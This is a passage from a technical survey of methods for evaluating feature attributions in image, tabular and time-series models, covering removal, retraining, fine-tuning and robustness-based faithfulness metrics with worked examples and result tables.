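Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that a mismatch between the removal step and the attribution method's baseline can bias the result. An evaluator who switches from zeros to realistic fill values should therefore recompute the attributions with the same values.

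### Weighting responses by how normal the input looks

Qiu and colleagues keep the usual replacement but reduce the model's probability when the altered image looks abnormal. A separate network, trained once on the original data, compares each image with every class. Writing h for the highest of these similarities, the inlier score is

w(x′) = [h(x′) − h(grey image)] / [h(x) − h(grey image)]

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The original image scores 1 and a fully grey one scores 0. The corrected deletion metric is

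Deletion⁺ = ∫₀¹ s(x_θ) × w(x_θ) dθ

where x_θ is the image after removal of the top share θ of its pixels. Lower values are better, as in ordinary deletion. The product is meant to estimate the probability that the image both belongs to the class and comes from the original distribution.

Multiplying by the inlier score corrects probabilities that are too high, but makes false drops worse. With an inlier score of 0.3, a wrongly confident probability of 0.9 becomes 0.27. But if the probability has fallen to 0.1 only because the image looks strange, it becomes 0.03, so the attribution gets credit for an even steeper fall. Dividing the integral by the total weight would avoid this, because abnormal images would then count for less instead of counting as low scores.

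Qiu and colleagues used the same inlier score to modify the attribution method RISE, and compared the result, RISE⁺, with the original:

| Data and classifier | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, RISE⁺ | Deletion⁺, RISE | Deletion⁺, RISE⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.070 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.069 |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.120 | 0.083 |
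| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.072 | 0.059 |

On VOC, a smaller collection of photographs, RISE scores better than RISE⁺ under ordinary deletion but worse under Deletion⁺. These results can't settle which metric is right, because RISE⁺ and Deletion⁺ use the same inlier score. The correction also requires training a detector for each data set, which took 68 minutes for VOC and 144 hours for ImageNet on four graphics processors.

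### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid removal altogether. A pixel in an ordinary digital image takes whole values from 0 to 255, and their metric changes each value by only 1:

1. Calculate the gradient of the model's error with respect to every pixel.
2. Raise or lower each pixel by 1, in whichever direction increases the error. This is a standard adversarial attack, the fast gradient sign method.
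3. Discard the image if its predicted class has not changed.
4. Restore the original pixels, starting with those that have the highest attributions, and record the probability of the original class at each step.
5. Take the area under the resulting curve. Higher is better.

They compared this metric with deletion and insertion on 15 combinations of data set and network. They scored 14 attribution methods, plus a map of random numbers and the output of an edge detector, neither of which uses the model. A sound metric should rank the random map last and the edge detector just above it. The final column shows how well the rankings from different combinations agreed, measured by Kendall's rank correlation.

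| Metric | Edge detector second to last | Random map last | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.236 |
| Insertion into a black image | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0.353 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.432 |
| One-step changes | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.466 |

The two control columns show that the metric reliably detects maps unrelated to the model. Deletion did not, since its average score for the random map was slightly better than for Grad-CAM (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better). The metric's lead in agreement over blurred insertion is small compared with the variation in the correlations, whose standard deviation across pairs of combinations is about 0.25 to 0.31, and consistent rankings may still be wrong.

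As with infidelity, the choice of perturbation largely determines which methods do well. For such small steps, the increase in the model's error is approximately

(1/255) × Σᵢ |∂(error)/∂xᵢ|

when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The best order therefore follows the size of the gradient, and SmoothGrad and the plain gradient took the top two places on all three data sets. Under blurred insertion, the plain gradient had the lowest average of all 14 methods. Like PGI and PGU, the metric therefore suits local attributions better than baseline-oriented ones.

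Nieradzik and colleagues also favour the metric because the probability rose or held steady in 96.7% of steps, compared with about 65% to 67% for the other metrics. They interpret drops in probability during restoration as signs of a distribution shift. But the attack changes every pixel in the direction that lowers the probability, so undoing it should nearly always raise the probability. In ordinary insertion, the probability may drop for reasons other than distribution shift, such as the return of a pixel that supports another class.

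It is also debatable whether the altered images resemble the model's training data. Their overall brightness distribution hardly changes, but if an invisible pattern reverses a prediction, the model is responding to something that natural photographs rarely contain.

### Retraining on the altered data: ROAR

Instead of making the inputs familiar to the model, evaluators can adapt the model to the inputs. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR:

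1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top t% of pixels with the average value for their colour channel.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger loss of accuracy means a better attribution method.
5. Repeat for several values of t, with several training runs for each, and compare the results with those for a random order.

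They tested 18 ways of computing attributions on three image collections, at five levels of removal, and trained five networks for each combination, 1,350 in total. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random orders and mostly did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did not.

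To show why retraining matters, Hooker and colleagues built an artificial data set with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible importance ranking would. Accuracy fell early when they didn't retrain the model, which made this ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and they started removing the informative ones.

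The example is less decisive than it looks, because all 16 features share a source of noise. In a simpler version, one feature contains signal plus noise, another contains only the noise, and a good model subtracts the second from the first. The least-squares model in the experiment does something similar, so it gives weight to features that contain no information about the label. Its accuracy falls without them because it uses them, and a faithful attribution should give them credit. ROAR gives them none because a new model can cancel the noise using the remaining features. Removal without retraining therefore correctly measured how much the original model depended on these features, while ROAR correctly measured whether the data could predict the label without them.

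### Information in the shape of the holes: ROAD

Retraining also creates a new problem. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that a retrained model can learn to predict the class from the pattern of removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. They describe it using mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

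I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C its class and M the mask that marks the removed pixels. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the metric is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would still add if the altered image were already known.

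Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and an attribution method marks the object perfectly. After the object is removed, the remaining pixels carry no information about the class, but the position of the hole carries one bit, enough to choose between two classes. If the hole is plain grey, its position is visible, so knowing the mask adds no information beyond what is in the image. The image then carries 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit about the class, so a retrained network can reach 100% accuracy, and a perfect attribution gets the worst possible score. If the fill hides the hole completely, the mask's one bit is missing from the image, and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

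This happens with real attribution methods. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, without the pixel values. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their method, remove and debias (ROAD), hides the holes and goes back to the original model:

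1. Set each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, solve the equations together.
2. Add a little random noise, so that a model cannot recognise the filled areas by their smoothness.
3. Measure the accuracy of the original model on the filled images, without retraining.

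They checked how closely different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods, using the Spearman correlation:

| Rankings compared | Holes filled with the average | Holes filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
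| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the removed pixels are filled in so that they are hard to detect, retraining the model hardly changes the ranking of attribution methods. Skipping retraining reduced the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The original model has not learned to predict the class from the pattern of removed pixels, so without retraining, hiding that pattern probably helps by making the images more natural rather than by reducing leakage.

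These figures measure consistency, and two tests can agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry attribution maps. ROAD's design suggests one reason. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so filling an isolated pixel from its neighbours nearly restores it, while filling a large patch does not. Deleting scattered pixels therefore removes less information than deleting a solid area, even when the map has marked the scattered pixels correctly. In ROAR, the retrained network can also infer isolated pixels from their surroundings. This may partly explain the results of Hooker and colleagues, who observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

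ROAD is also limited to data in which neighbouring features have similar values. It has no obvious equivalent for a loan application, where the column next to income may be the applicant's age.

### Fine-tuning on random gaps: F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) adapts the model to gaps in general, without using the explanations under test. The model therefore cannot learn which gaps an attribution method makes for each class, and the same adapted model can be used to evaluate every method.

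1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs from which random features are missing, up to a share β of all n features.
2. Take the k features with the highest attributions and remove a random selection of them. The number removed is a chosen share α of k, but never more than βn.
3. Record how much the copy's accuracy falls, averaged over several random selections. A larger fall is better.
4. Do the same with the remaining n − k features. Here a smaller fall is better.

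Suppose an image has 1,000 patches, the explanation includes 400 of them, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Without the limit, the test would remove 200 patches. With it, the test removes 100, which is no more than were removed from images during the copy's fine-tuning.

The limit controls the number of gaps but not their arrangement. Fine-tuning scatters gaps over the whole image, whereas the test confines them to the area the explanation marks. A compact explanation can therefore produce clusters of gaps that were very rare in fine-tuning.

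To test the metric, Zheng and colleagues took a good explanation and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise. The correct ranking runs from the least noise to the most. The table shows how well each metric recovered this ranking when it removed important features, with the signs reversed so that 1 is perfect. R-Fidelity is an earlier metric that also removes random selections of features but does not fine-tune the model.

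| Images and explanation | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing random selections accounts for much of the improvement, since R-Fidelity already has a perfect score in three of the four rows. Fine-tuning makes a clear difference for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where the other metrics ranked noisier explanations higher. Noise breaks Grad-CAM's smooth regions into scattered pixels, and scattered holes may disturb a network more than one large hole. The test has a similar weakness, because a metric that simply penalized scattered maps would also recover the correct order.

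On two text data sets, ordinary removal already gave the correct ranking, and fine-tuning added nothing. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to language models being robust to missing words. They recommend measuring a model's accuracy with random parts of the input missing, and using the simpler metric if accuracy holds up. This check takes little compute and is worth running for every model, since Edin and colleagues' experience with GPT-2 suggests that some language models handle replaced words badly.

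Zheng and colleagues also address how many features an explanation should name. For an idealised model whose features fall into distinct levels of importance, they prove that the drop in accuracy grows with k until k reaches the size of the most important group, and eventually shrinks as the selection takes in less important features. The proof assumes that the attributions rank the features correctly, so the peak can't be used to test the ranking.

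### Keeping the top features instead

Cai and colleagues offer another reason why ROAR rated well-founded methods below random. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions, so features with strongly negative attributions stay in the image, and these may still help a new network recognise the class.

A feature can support a class and still have a negative attribution. Suppose a patch of sky adds 1 to the logit for "kite" and 2 to the logit for "parachute". If the two logits were equal without the patch, adding it lowers the probability of "kite" from 0.50 to 0.27, so the patch gets a negative attribution for "kite". Once ROAR has removed the stronger evidence, a retrained network can learn to use the sky to tell kites from teapots.

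Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest. They propose several variants:

- Keep and retrain (KEAR) trains a new network on the features that remain. Higher accuracy is better.
- Keep and fine-tune (KAFT) starts from the explained network and adjusts it on part of the altered data.
- KAFT-C adjusts only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster than KEAR.
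- |RAFT-C| also adjusts only the final layer, but removes the features with the largest absolute attributions. Lower accuracy is better.

They summarise an attribution method by the area between its KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| accuracy curves, where a larger area is better:

| Data and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
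| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Integrated Gradients comes first in four of the five rows. Cai and colleagues treat this result on the three smaller data sets as support for their metrics because they expected it on theoretical grounds. But Integrated Gradients uses the same baseline as the removal step, which gives it an advantage. When it did badly on the Swin transformer, they looked for the cause in the attribution method, suggesting among other things that effects can cancel along the path from the baseline. For s = (x₁ − x₂)², Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to both features at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), although changing either feature alone would change the score. This is a weakness of Integrated Gradients, but the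 metric may also be at fault, and an expected ranking can't validate the metric unless an unexpected ranking could also count against it.

Information can also leak through the mask when features are kept, but the leak then raises a method's score instead of lowering it, because high accuracy now counts in the method's favor. If an attribution method marked a different corner of the image for each predicted class, a retrained network could predict the class from the corner, and the method would score highly on KEAR. Adjusting only the final layer probably limits this but may not stop it. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping features and found that the attribution methods' scores barely differed.

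### Whether a retrained model can test the original

The main objection to retraining is that it replaces the model being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that AOPC measures a single model, while ROAR measures a series of new ones and so indicates how well an attribution method finds the data set's key features.

Hooker and colleagues anticipated this. They argue that if a new model trained without certain inputs is less accurate, those inputs were very likely informative to the original model too, since both have the same architecture. If accuracy holds, either the inputs were uninformative or other inputs carry the same information. They suggest detecting such redundancy by removing more and more features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

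The argument is reasonable as a statement about averages, but it can fail for a particular model. Suppose x₄ is an exact copy of x₁ throughout the data, and the explained model is again 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. If the evaluator removes x₁ and retrains, the new model can give x₄ a weight of 3 and predict just as well. By ROAR's measure, x₁ is then dispensable, although the explained model depends on it more than on any other feature. If performance falls once x₄ is removed too, that shows that the pair matters but not which of the two the original model used.

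ROAR can also make the opposite error. If the original model did not use a useful feature, the retrained model may learn to use it, and ROAR would then give a better score to an attribution that wrongly marks the feature as important to the original model.

Fine-tuning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. KAFT-C leaves most of the explained network unchanged, while F-Fidelity may alter all of it. An evaluator can check that the adapted copy gives the same scores as the original on unaltered inputs, but equal scores don't prove that both use the same features. Developers could instead train the model on inputs with random gaps from the start, so that the model they explain is also the one they test. An outside auditor can't do this, and it may change the deployed model's accuracy.

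The repairs answer different questions, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong:

| Test | Model tested | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal with a fixed replacement value | The explained model | How far is the score from its value at this reference? |
| Removal with realistic fills | The explained model | What does the score lose when the other features must stand in for this one? |
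| Deletion⁺ | The explained model, with a separate detector | How soon does the image stop being a normal example of its class? |
| One-step changes | The explained model | Where is the prediction most sensitive to tiny changes? |
| ROAD | The explained model | How much accuracy is lost when these pixels blend into their surroundings? |
| F-Fidelity | One copy, fine-tuned on random gaps | Does a model used to gaps depend on these features? |
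| KAFT-C | The explained model with an adjusted final layer | Are these features enough for the internal features the model has learned? |
| KEAR | New models | Are these features enough to learn the task? |
| ROAR | New models | How well can the task be learned without these features? |

A lender that must explain a refusal needs to test the model that made the decision, using replacement values that real applicants could have. ROAR is a better fit for a hospital deciding whether to stop collecting a measurement, because the hospital would retrain its model without that measurement anyway.

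## Outliers, noise, missing values and class imbalance in the data being explained

Realistic replacement values help little if the data were already unusual. An applicant may earn far more than anyone else in the records, a sensor may add noise, a field may be empty, or one class may greatly outnumber another. Such anomalies can change the model's score, the explanation, or a metric's ranking of attribution methods, and "robustness" can refer to any of the three.

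Most research on anomalies measures how stable explanations are. In this section, only the studies on robust insertion and deletion and on differences between classes test a metric's results.

### Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced alongside infidelity, is the largest change in the attribution vector within a distance r of the input. Average sensitivity is the mean change over the same neighbourhood:

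Max-sensitivity = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

Average sensitivity = E over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

Lower max-sensitivity means a more stable explanation, and the measure stays finite as long as the attributions do. An older measure divides each change in the attribution by the distance the input moved. That ratio has no upper limit for the gradient of a network with kinks, because the gradient can jump between two almost identical inputs.

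Evaluators usually estimate max-sensitivity from random samples, and the estimate can only rise or stay the same as they draw more. Estimates from different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable. Average sensitivity doesn't systematically rise with more samples, but it can hide a rare jump in the attributions.

Neither measure tests faithfulness. In the four-feature model s(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the gradient is (3, 2, 1, 0) everywhere, so its sensitivity is 0. SHAP values with an all-zero reference are (3x₁, 2x₂, x₃, 0), which gives a max-sensitivity of 0.3 for r = 0.1. Both attributions are correct, but the SHAP values change with the input because the features' contributions change.

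The two properties are still related. Yeh and colleagues proved that if an attribution changes much faster than the model does, its infidelity must be high somewhere near the input. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of each handwritten digit lowered its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But on ImageNet, the attribution with the lowest infidelity (0.04) also had the highest max-sensitivity (1.33) of the seven compared.

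### When the model is unstable

Kiourti and colleagues argue that sensitivity scores often count the model's own instability against the attribution method. The usual tests assume that the model treats inputs as similar if they look similar or have similar values. In one example, a network misclassified about half of the images altered with uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of at most 0.06. An accurate explanation should change when the model's output changes that much.

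Their alternative, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), compares the original only with inputs that are close to it and also have a similar logit for the predicted class:

OSR(x) = E[‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖], where |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

Lower values are better. To find such inputs, they train a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images resembling a given set, on about 1,500 copies of the image. This took 46 seconds for a small photograph and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

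They trained an accurate and an inaccurate network on each of three image collections, stopping the inaccurate one after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. Average sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last on the accurate CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the inaccurate one. On chest X-rays, its ranking of Guided Backpropagation fell from third to last. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks in every collection.

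The first half of this result supports their argument, since sensitivity rankings depended on the network. The consistency of OSR is weaker evidence because the formula uses raw attributions, so a method that always returns small numbers will score well on any network. The output condition can also be very loose. The generated images that Kiourti and colleagues show may differ from the original by up to 5 in the logit, enough to change the odds of a class by a factor of about 148 if the other logits stay the same.

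Inputs with equal scores can also have different correct attributions. In the running example, raising x₁ by 0.04 and lowering x₂ by 0.06 leaves the score at 6, but the SHAP values change from (3, 2, 1, 0) to (3.12, 1.88, 1, 0). OSR counts this as instability, although the new values are correct.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured faithfulness correlation. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest correlation, while Integrated Gradients was less stable but had a higher correlation. They ask whether stability and faithfulness conflict. Their choice of test could also explain the result, because they replaced large sets of pixels with a baseline, which favours baseline-oriented attributions over gradients. Their results concern the stability of explanations, and they did not test whether anomalies change the results of a faithfulness metric.

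### Explaining why an input is an outlier

Users often want an explanation because something looks abnormal. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, consider a model that predicts a building's energy use from measurements such as temperature and humidity. When actual use y differs greatly from the prediction f(x), the operator wants to know which measurements are responsible.

An obvious approach is to apply an attribution method to the deviation f(x) − y instead of to the prediction. Idé and Abe proved that this makes no difference for three common methods:

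- Integrated Gradients uses derivatives with respect to the features, and subtracting y does not change them.
- Shapley values use differences between expected outputs with and without a feature, so y cancels.
- LIME fits a linear model, and y only changes its intercept.

If the four-feature model predicts 6, all three methods therefore give the same attributions whether the observed value y is 5, 6 or 60. Faithfulness metrics cannot detect that the attributions ignore y, because y also cancels from every score drop: [s(x) − y] − [s(x′) − y] = s(x) − s(x′). An attribution can be perfectly faithful to the model and still contain no information about why the case is abnormal.

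Idé and Abe's alternative, likelihood compensation, looks for the small correction δ to the input that would make the observed value most likely:

δ* = argmin over δ of [y − f(x + δ)]²/(2σ²) + (λ/2)‖δ‖² + ν Σᵢ|δᵢ|

Here σ² is the expected variance of the prediction error, and λ and ν keep the correction small. If the model predicts 6 and the observed value is 5, the smallest correction is (−0.21, −0.14, −0.07, 0). If the observed value is 7, all the signs reverse.

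Idé and Abe tested this on f(x) = 2cos(πx₁)sin(πx₂) at (0.5, 0), where the prediction is 0, with observed values of +1 and −1. Only likelihood compensation gave different attributions for the two observed values. However, the function is symmetric around this point, so each observation has two equally small corrections in opposite directions, and the result may depend on where the search starts. Likelihood compensation assumes that the observed value y is roughly right. If y is far outside the expected range of error, they regard the attribution problem as ill-posed.

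### Outliers in the reference data

An ordinary input can also get a misleading explanation if a few extreme records shift the average that Shapley values use for comparison.

Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, propose median-SHAP for models that predict how long patients will survive. Survival times are skewed, because some patients do not experience the event during the study. Median-SHAP keeps the Shapley formula but gives each set of known features S the median model score over the reference records instead of the mean:

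v(S) = medianᵢ s(x_S, rᵢ)

The features in S keep the patient's values, and the other features take their values from reference record rᵢ. The attributions then add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the median prediction.

One of their examples is a model with one feature, x. Its score is −x, with another 1,000 subtracted when x exceeds 0.99. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rare extreme scores pull the average down to −10.5. At x = 0.5, the score is −0.5, which is 10 above the average, so ordinary SHAP gives the feature an attribution of 10. Median-SHAP gives it 0, because the median score is also −0.5.

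They tested the method on 500 heart-attack patients and 198 breast-cancer patients. For each group, they trained one model to predict survival time and another to predict whether the first model's output was above its median. They then explained the first model with both median-SHAP and ordinary SHAP, and compared the results with ordinary SHAP values for the second model. Median-SHAP was closer to those values for three of the four features in each group. For the heart-attack patients, switching from ordinary SHAP to median-SHAP reduced the mean difference for age from 7.84 to 1.87, but the difference for congestive heart failure grew in size from 0.54 to 1.03. Since the second model separates patients at the median, the comparison favours a method that uses the median as its reference.

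A median can also be unaffected by a large minority. Suppose a model's score is s = 3x₁, where x₁ is 1 for 40% of patients and 0 for the rest. For a patient with x₁ = 0, ordinary SHAP gives −1.2 because many other patients have a higher score. Median-SHAP gives 0, as if every patient had x₁ = 0.

An evaluator who switches to median-SHAP, the study's proposal, should also switch the metric's replacement values to medians. In the earlier example, x₁ was 0 in 99 records and 100 in one. If the other features are 0 in every record, x₁ gets an attribution of 3 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) with a median reference of 0. If the metric still replaces x₁ with its mean of 1, the score does not drop, and infidelity includes a squared error of 9 for a correct attribution.

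### Noisy inputs: robust insertion and deletion

Noise may alter both the explanation and the model's responses. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) proposes MeTFA to stabilise the explanation. MeTFA explains several noisy copies of an input and estimates the median attribution for each feature. Each copy's attribution has an even chance of being above the true median, so the number above it follows a binomial distribution. This gives a confidence interval for the median without assuming any shape for the noise in the attributions. MeTFA then averages only the attributions inside the interval. With ten copies and a 95% interval, it keeps the second to the eighth smallest, so it works like a trimmed mean.

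Most of MeTFA's gain in stability comes from averaging. With 50 noisy copies, MeTFA reduced the standard deviation of gradient maps on ResNet50 to about 26% of its original value. Judging by Gan and colleagues' comparison with SmoothGrad, plain averaging would have reduced it to about 28%.

They also modified the insertion and deletion metrics. The attribution map stays fixed while the metric runs on noisy copies x + n of the image:

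Robust insertion = E[insertion(x + n, φ)]

Robust deletion = E[deletion(x + n, φ)]

The robust overall score is robust insertion minus robust deletion, and higher scores are better. The table compares original and MeTFA-smoothed maps for 1,000 images. ScoreCAM combines a network's internal activation maps, and IGOS searches for a small decisive region.

| Method | Overall, original | Overall, smoothed | Robust overall, original | Robust overall, smoothed |
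|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.539 | 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.281 |

For ScoreCAM and RISE, the original maps score higher than the smoothed ones on the ordinary metric but lower on the robust metric. Noise in the evaluation data can therefore reverse a metric's ranking.

Gan and colleagues suspect that the original maps fit fragile features that disappear under noise. But a faithful explanation should include any fragile feature the model relied on for the image being explained. The ordinary score suits understanding one decision, while the robust score suits learning what the model relies on across similar images.

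The size of the gain is harder to trust. The metric divides each curve by the score of the complete noisy image, so a few copies with very low scores could dominate the result, as with the ratios discussed earlier. The robust insertion scores of about 1.3 for the smoothed ScoreCAM and RISE maps may reflect this. For ScoreCAM, the whole gain came from insertion, while robust deletion became slightly worse (0.428 against 0.404). The paper also gives the noise parameter as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another, and these values would produce very different images. Taking the median over the noisy copies would show whether the reversal depends on a few of them.

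### Noisy training data: a simulated furnace

Noise in the training data can also damage the model before anyone explains it. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, simulated an electric arc furnace and trained models to predict the carbon content of its steel. The simulator gave them the true effect of each input, which is not available from a real furnace. They added increasing amounts of noise to the training data, retrained the models, and explained the models' predictions on clean data.

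An explanation's score is 1 minus the mean squared difference between the explanation and the true effects, after both are multiplied by the feature values and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A perfect explanation scores 1, and random results scored about 0.55. Scores for gradient-based explanations generally fell as noise made the models less accurate. A little noise improved the explanations of LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, possibly because it smoothed the model. SHAP and LIME scored poorly even without noise.

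The poor SHAP results may come partly from the scoring, because multiplying SHAP values by the feature values counts the distance from the reference twice. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their score may favour gradient-like methods.

The score may also be too high. In a simpler test, a group of neural networks trained on random inputs still scored about 0.75 with gradient-based explanations. Multiplying both sides of the comparison by the same feature values could create some of this agreement.

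The experiment tests the model and the explanation together. If the model learns the wrong relationship from noisy data, a faithful explanation will show that relationship and get a low score. The results are relevant to an engineer who wants to learn about the furnace, but they do not show how noise affects a faithfulness metric.

### Missing values

Few experiments appear to have tested how missing values affect faithfulness metrics, but the metrics' definitions imply several problems. Many models need a complete table, so developers impute missing values, meaning they fill each gap with an estimate, often the column's average. The model then receives the estimate as if it were a real measurement.

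Imputation affects the attribution first. If x₁ is missing and the developer fills it with the average, its SHAP value in a linear model is 0. If the reference is all zeros instead, x₁ may get a large attribution. A lender could then tell an applicant that they were refused because of their income, although they never stated one.

The same estimate may also be the metric's replacement value. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* that replacing a value with 0 in standardised data amounts to replacing it with the mean. If developers also fill gaps with the mean, every missing value is already 0, so the metric cannot remove it by setting it to 0.

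This changes the ranking of attribution methods. Suppose x₁ in the four-feature model is missing and stored as 0, while the other features are 1, so the model's score is 3. The gradient still ranks x₁ first, which gives the removal curve 3, 3, 1, 0, 0 and an AOPC of 1.6. SHAP gives x₁ an attribution of 0 and ranks x₂ first, which gives an AOPC of 2.2. The gradient correctly indicates that changing x₁ would affect the model's score, but its AOPC is lower because removing x₁ sets it to 0, the value it already has.

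Missing values can also make average infidelity low even when the attributions for the measured values are poor. When the attribution and the observed drop are both 0 because the value was missing, the prediction error is 0, and many such zeros lower the average. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting infidelity separately for measured and imputed values.

Some tables have an extra column that marks whether a value was missing. If the evaluator replaces an income with the average but leaves the marker as "measured", the record describes an applicant who earns exactly the average. To test what happens when the income is unknown, the evaluator has to change the value and the marker together. Filling in the missing values in several plausible ways and repeating the evaluation would show how much the metric's result depends on the imputation.

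### Scores that differ by predicted class

A metric may work well for one class and poorly for another. If a network has learned to associate flat stretches of a signal with class 0, replacing points with zeros may strengthen a class 0 prediction even when the attribution is correct.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* tested five attribution methods on four time-series data sets. The study used the area between the two removal curves, here called the degradation score (DS), and sampled up to 300 series from each class. Its correction subtracts a penalty for differences between classes:

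Adjusted DS = mean DS − α × Δ, where Δ = ½|DS₁ − DS₀|

DS₀ and DS₁ are the averages for the two classes. With more than two classes, Δ is half the average difference between pairs of classes. The study set α to 1.

When two classes are equally large and α is 1, the adjusted score is simply the lower of the two class averages, because (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2 = min(a, b). The class averages therefore follow from the published results. The table shows them for one network on the data set FordB, with points replaced by 0:

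| Attribution method | Mean DS | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Occlusion | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.091 | 0.013 | 0.169 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.081 | 0.015 | 0.147 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.069 | −0.004 | −0.134 |
| Gradient | −0.072 | 0.015 | −0.159 |

Almost all the differences between methods come from class 1. In class 0, the five averages lie within 0.02 of each other, and the gradient does as well as Feature Occlusion.

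The two classes in FordB are almost equally common, so imbalance did not cause this effect. But imbalance determines how much the effect changes the overall score. With the same network and the same quality of explanation in each class, Feature Occlusion's mean would be 0.173 if class 1 made up 90% of the data and 0.033 if it made up 10%.

The penalty can produce misleading scores when classes differ in size, although the study recommends it particularly for such data. Suppose a method scores 1 in a class with 10% of the inputs and 0 in the other class. The mean is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.5, so the adjusted score is −0.4. A negative score normally means that the ranking is backwards, but neither class has a negative average. Using the mean of the class averages instead of the mean over all inputs prevents this, and reporting each class's average separately would make the penalty unnecessary.

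### Checking the class scores against known locations

Differences between classes might reflect real differences in the quality of the attributions. To investigate, Baer and colleagues created eight data sets with equal numbers of series in each class. Each series had 150 time points, with background noise and one pattern that identified the class. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. In four data sets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long.

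They compared DS with a score for finding the pattern's location. This second score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the points with the highest attributions lie inside the pattern. They adjusted it for the share of points the pattern covers:

Adjusted area = (area − share) / (1 − share)

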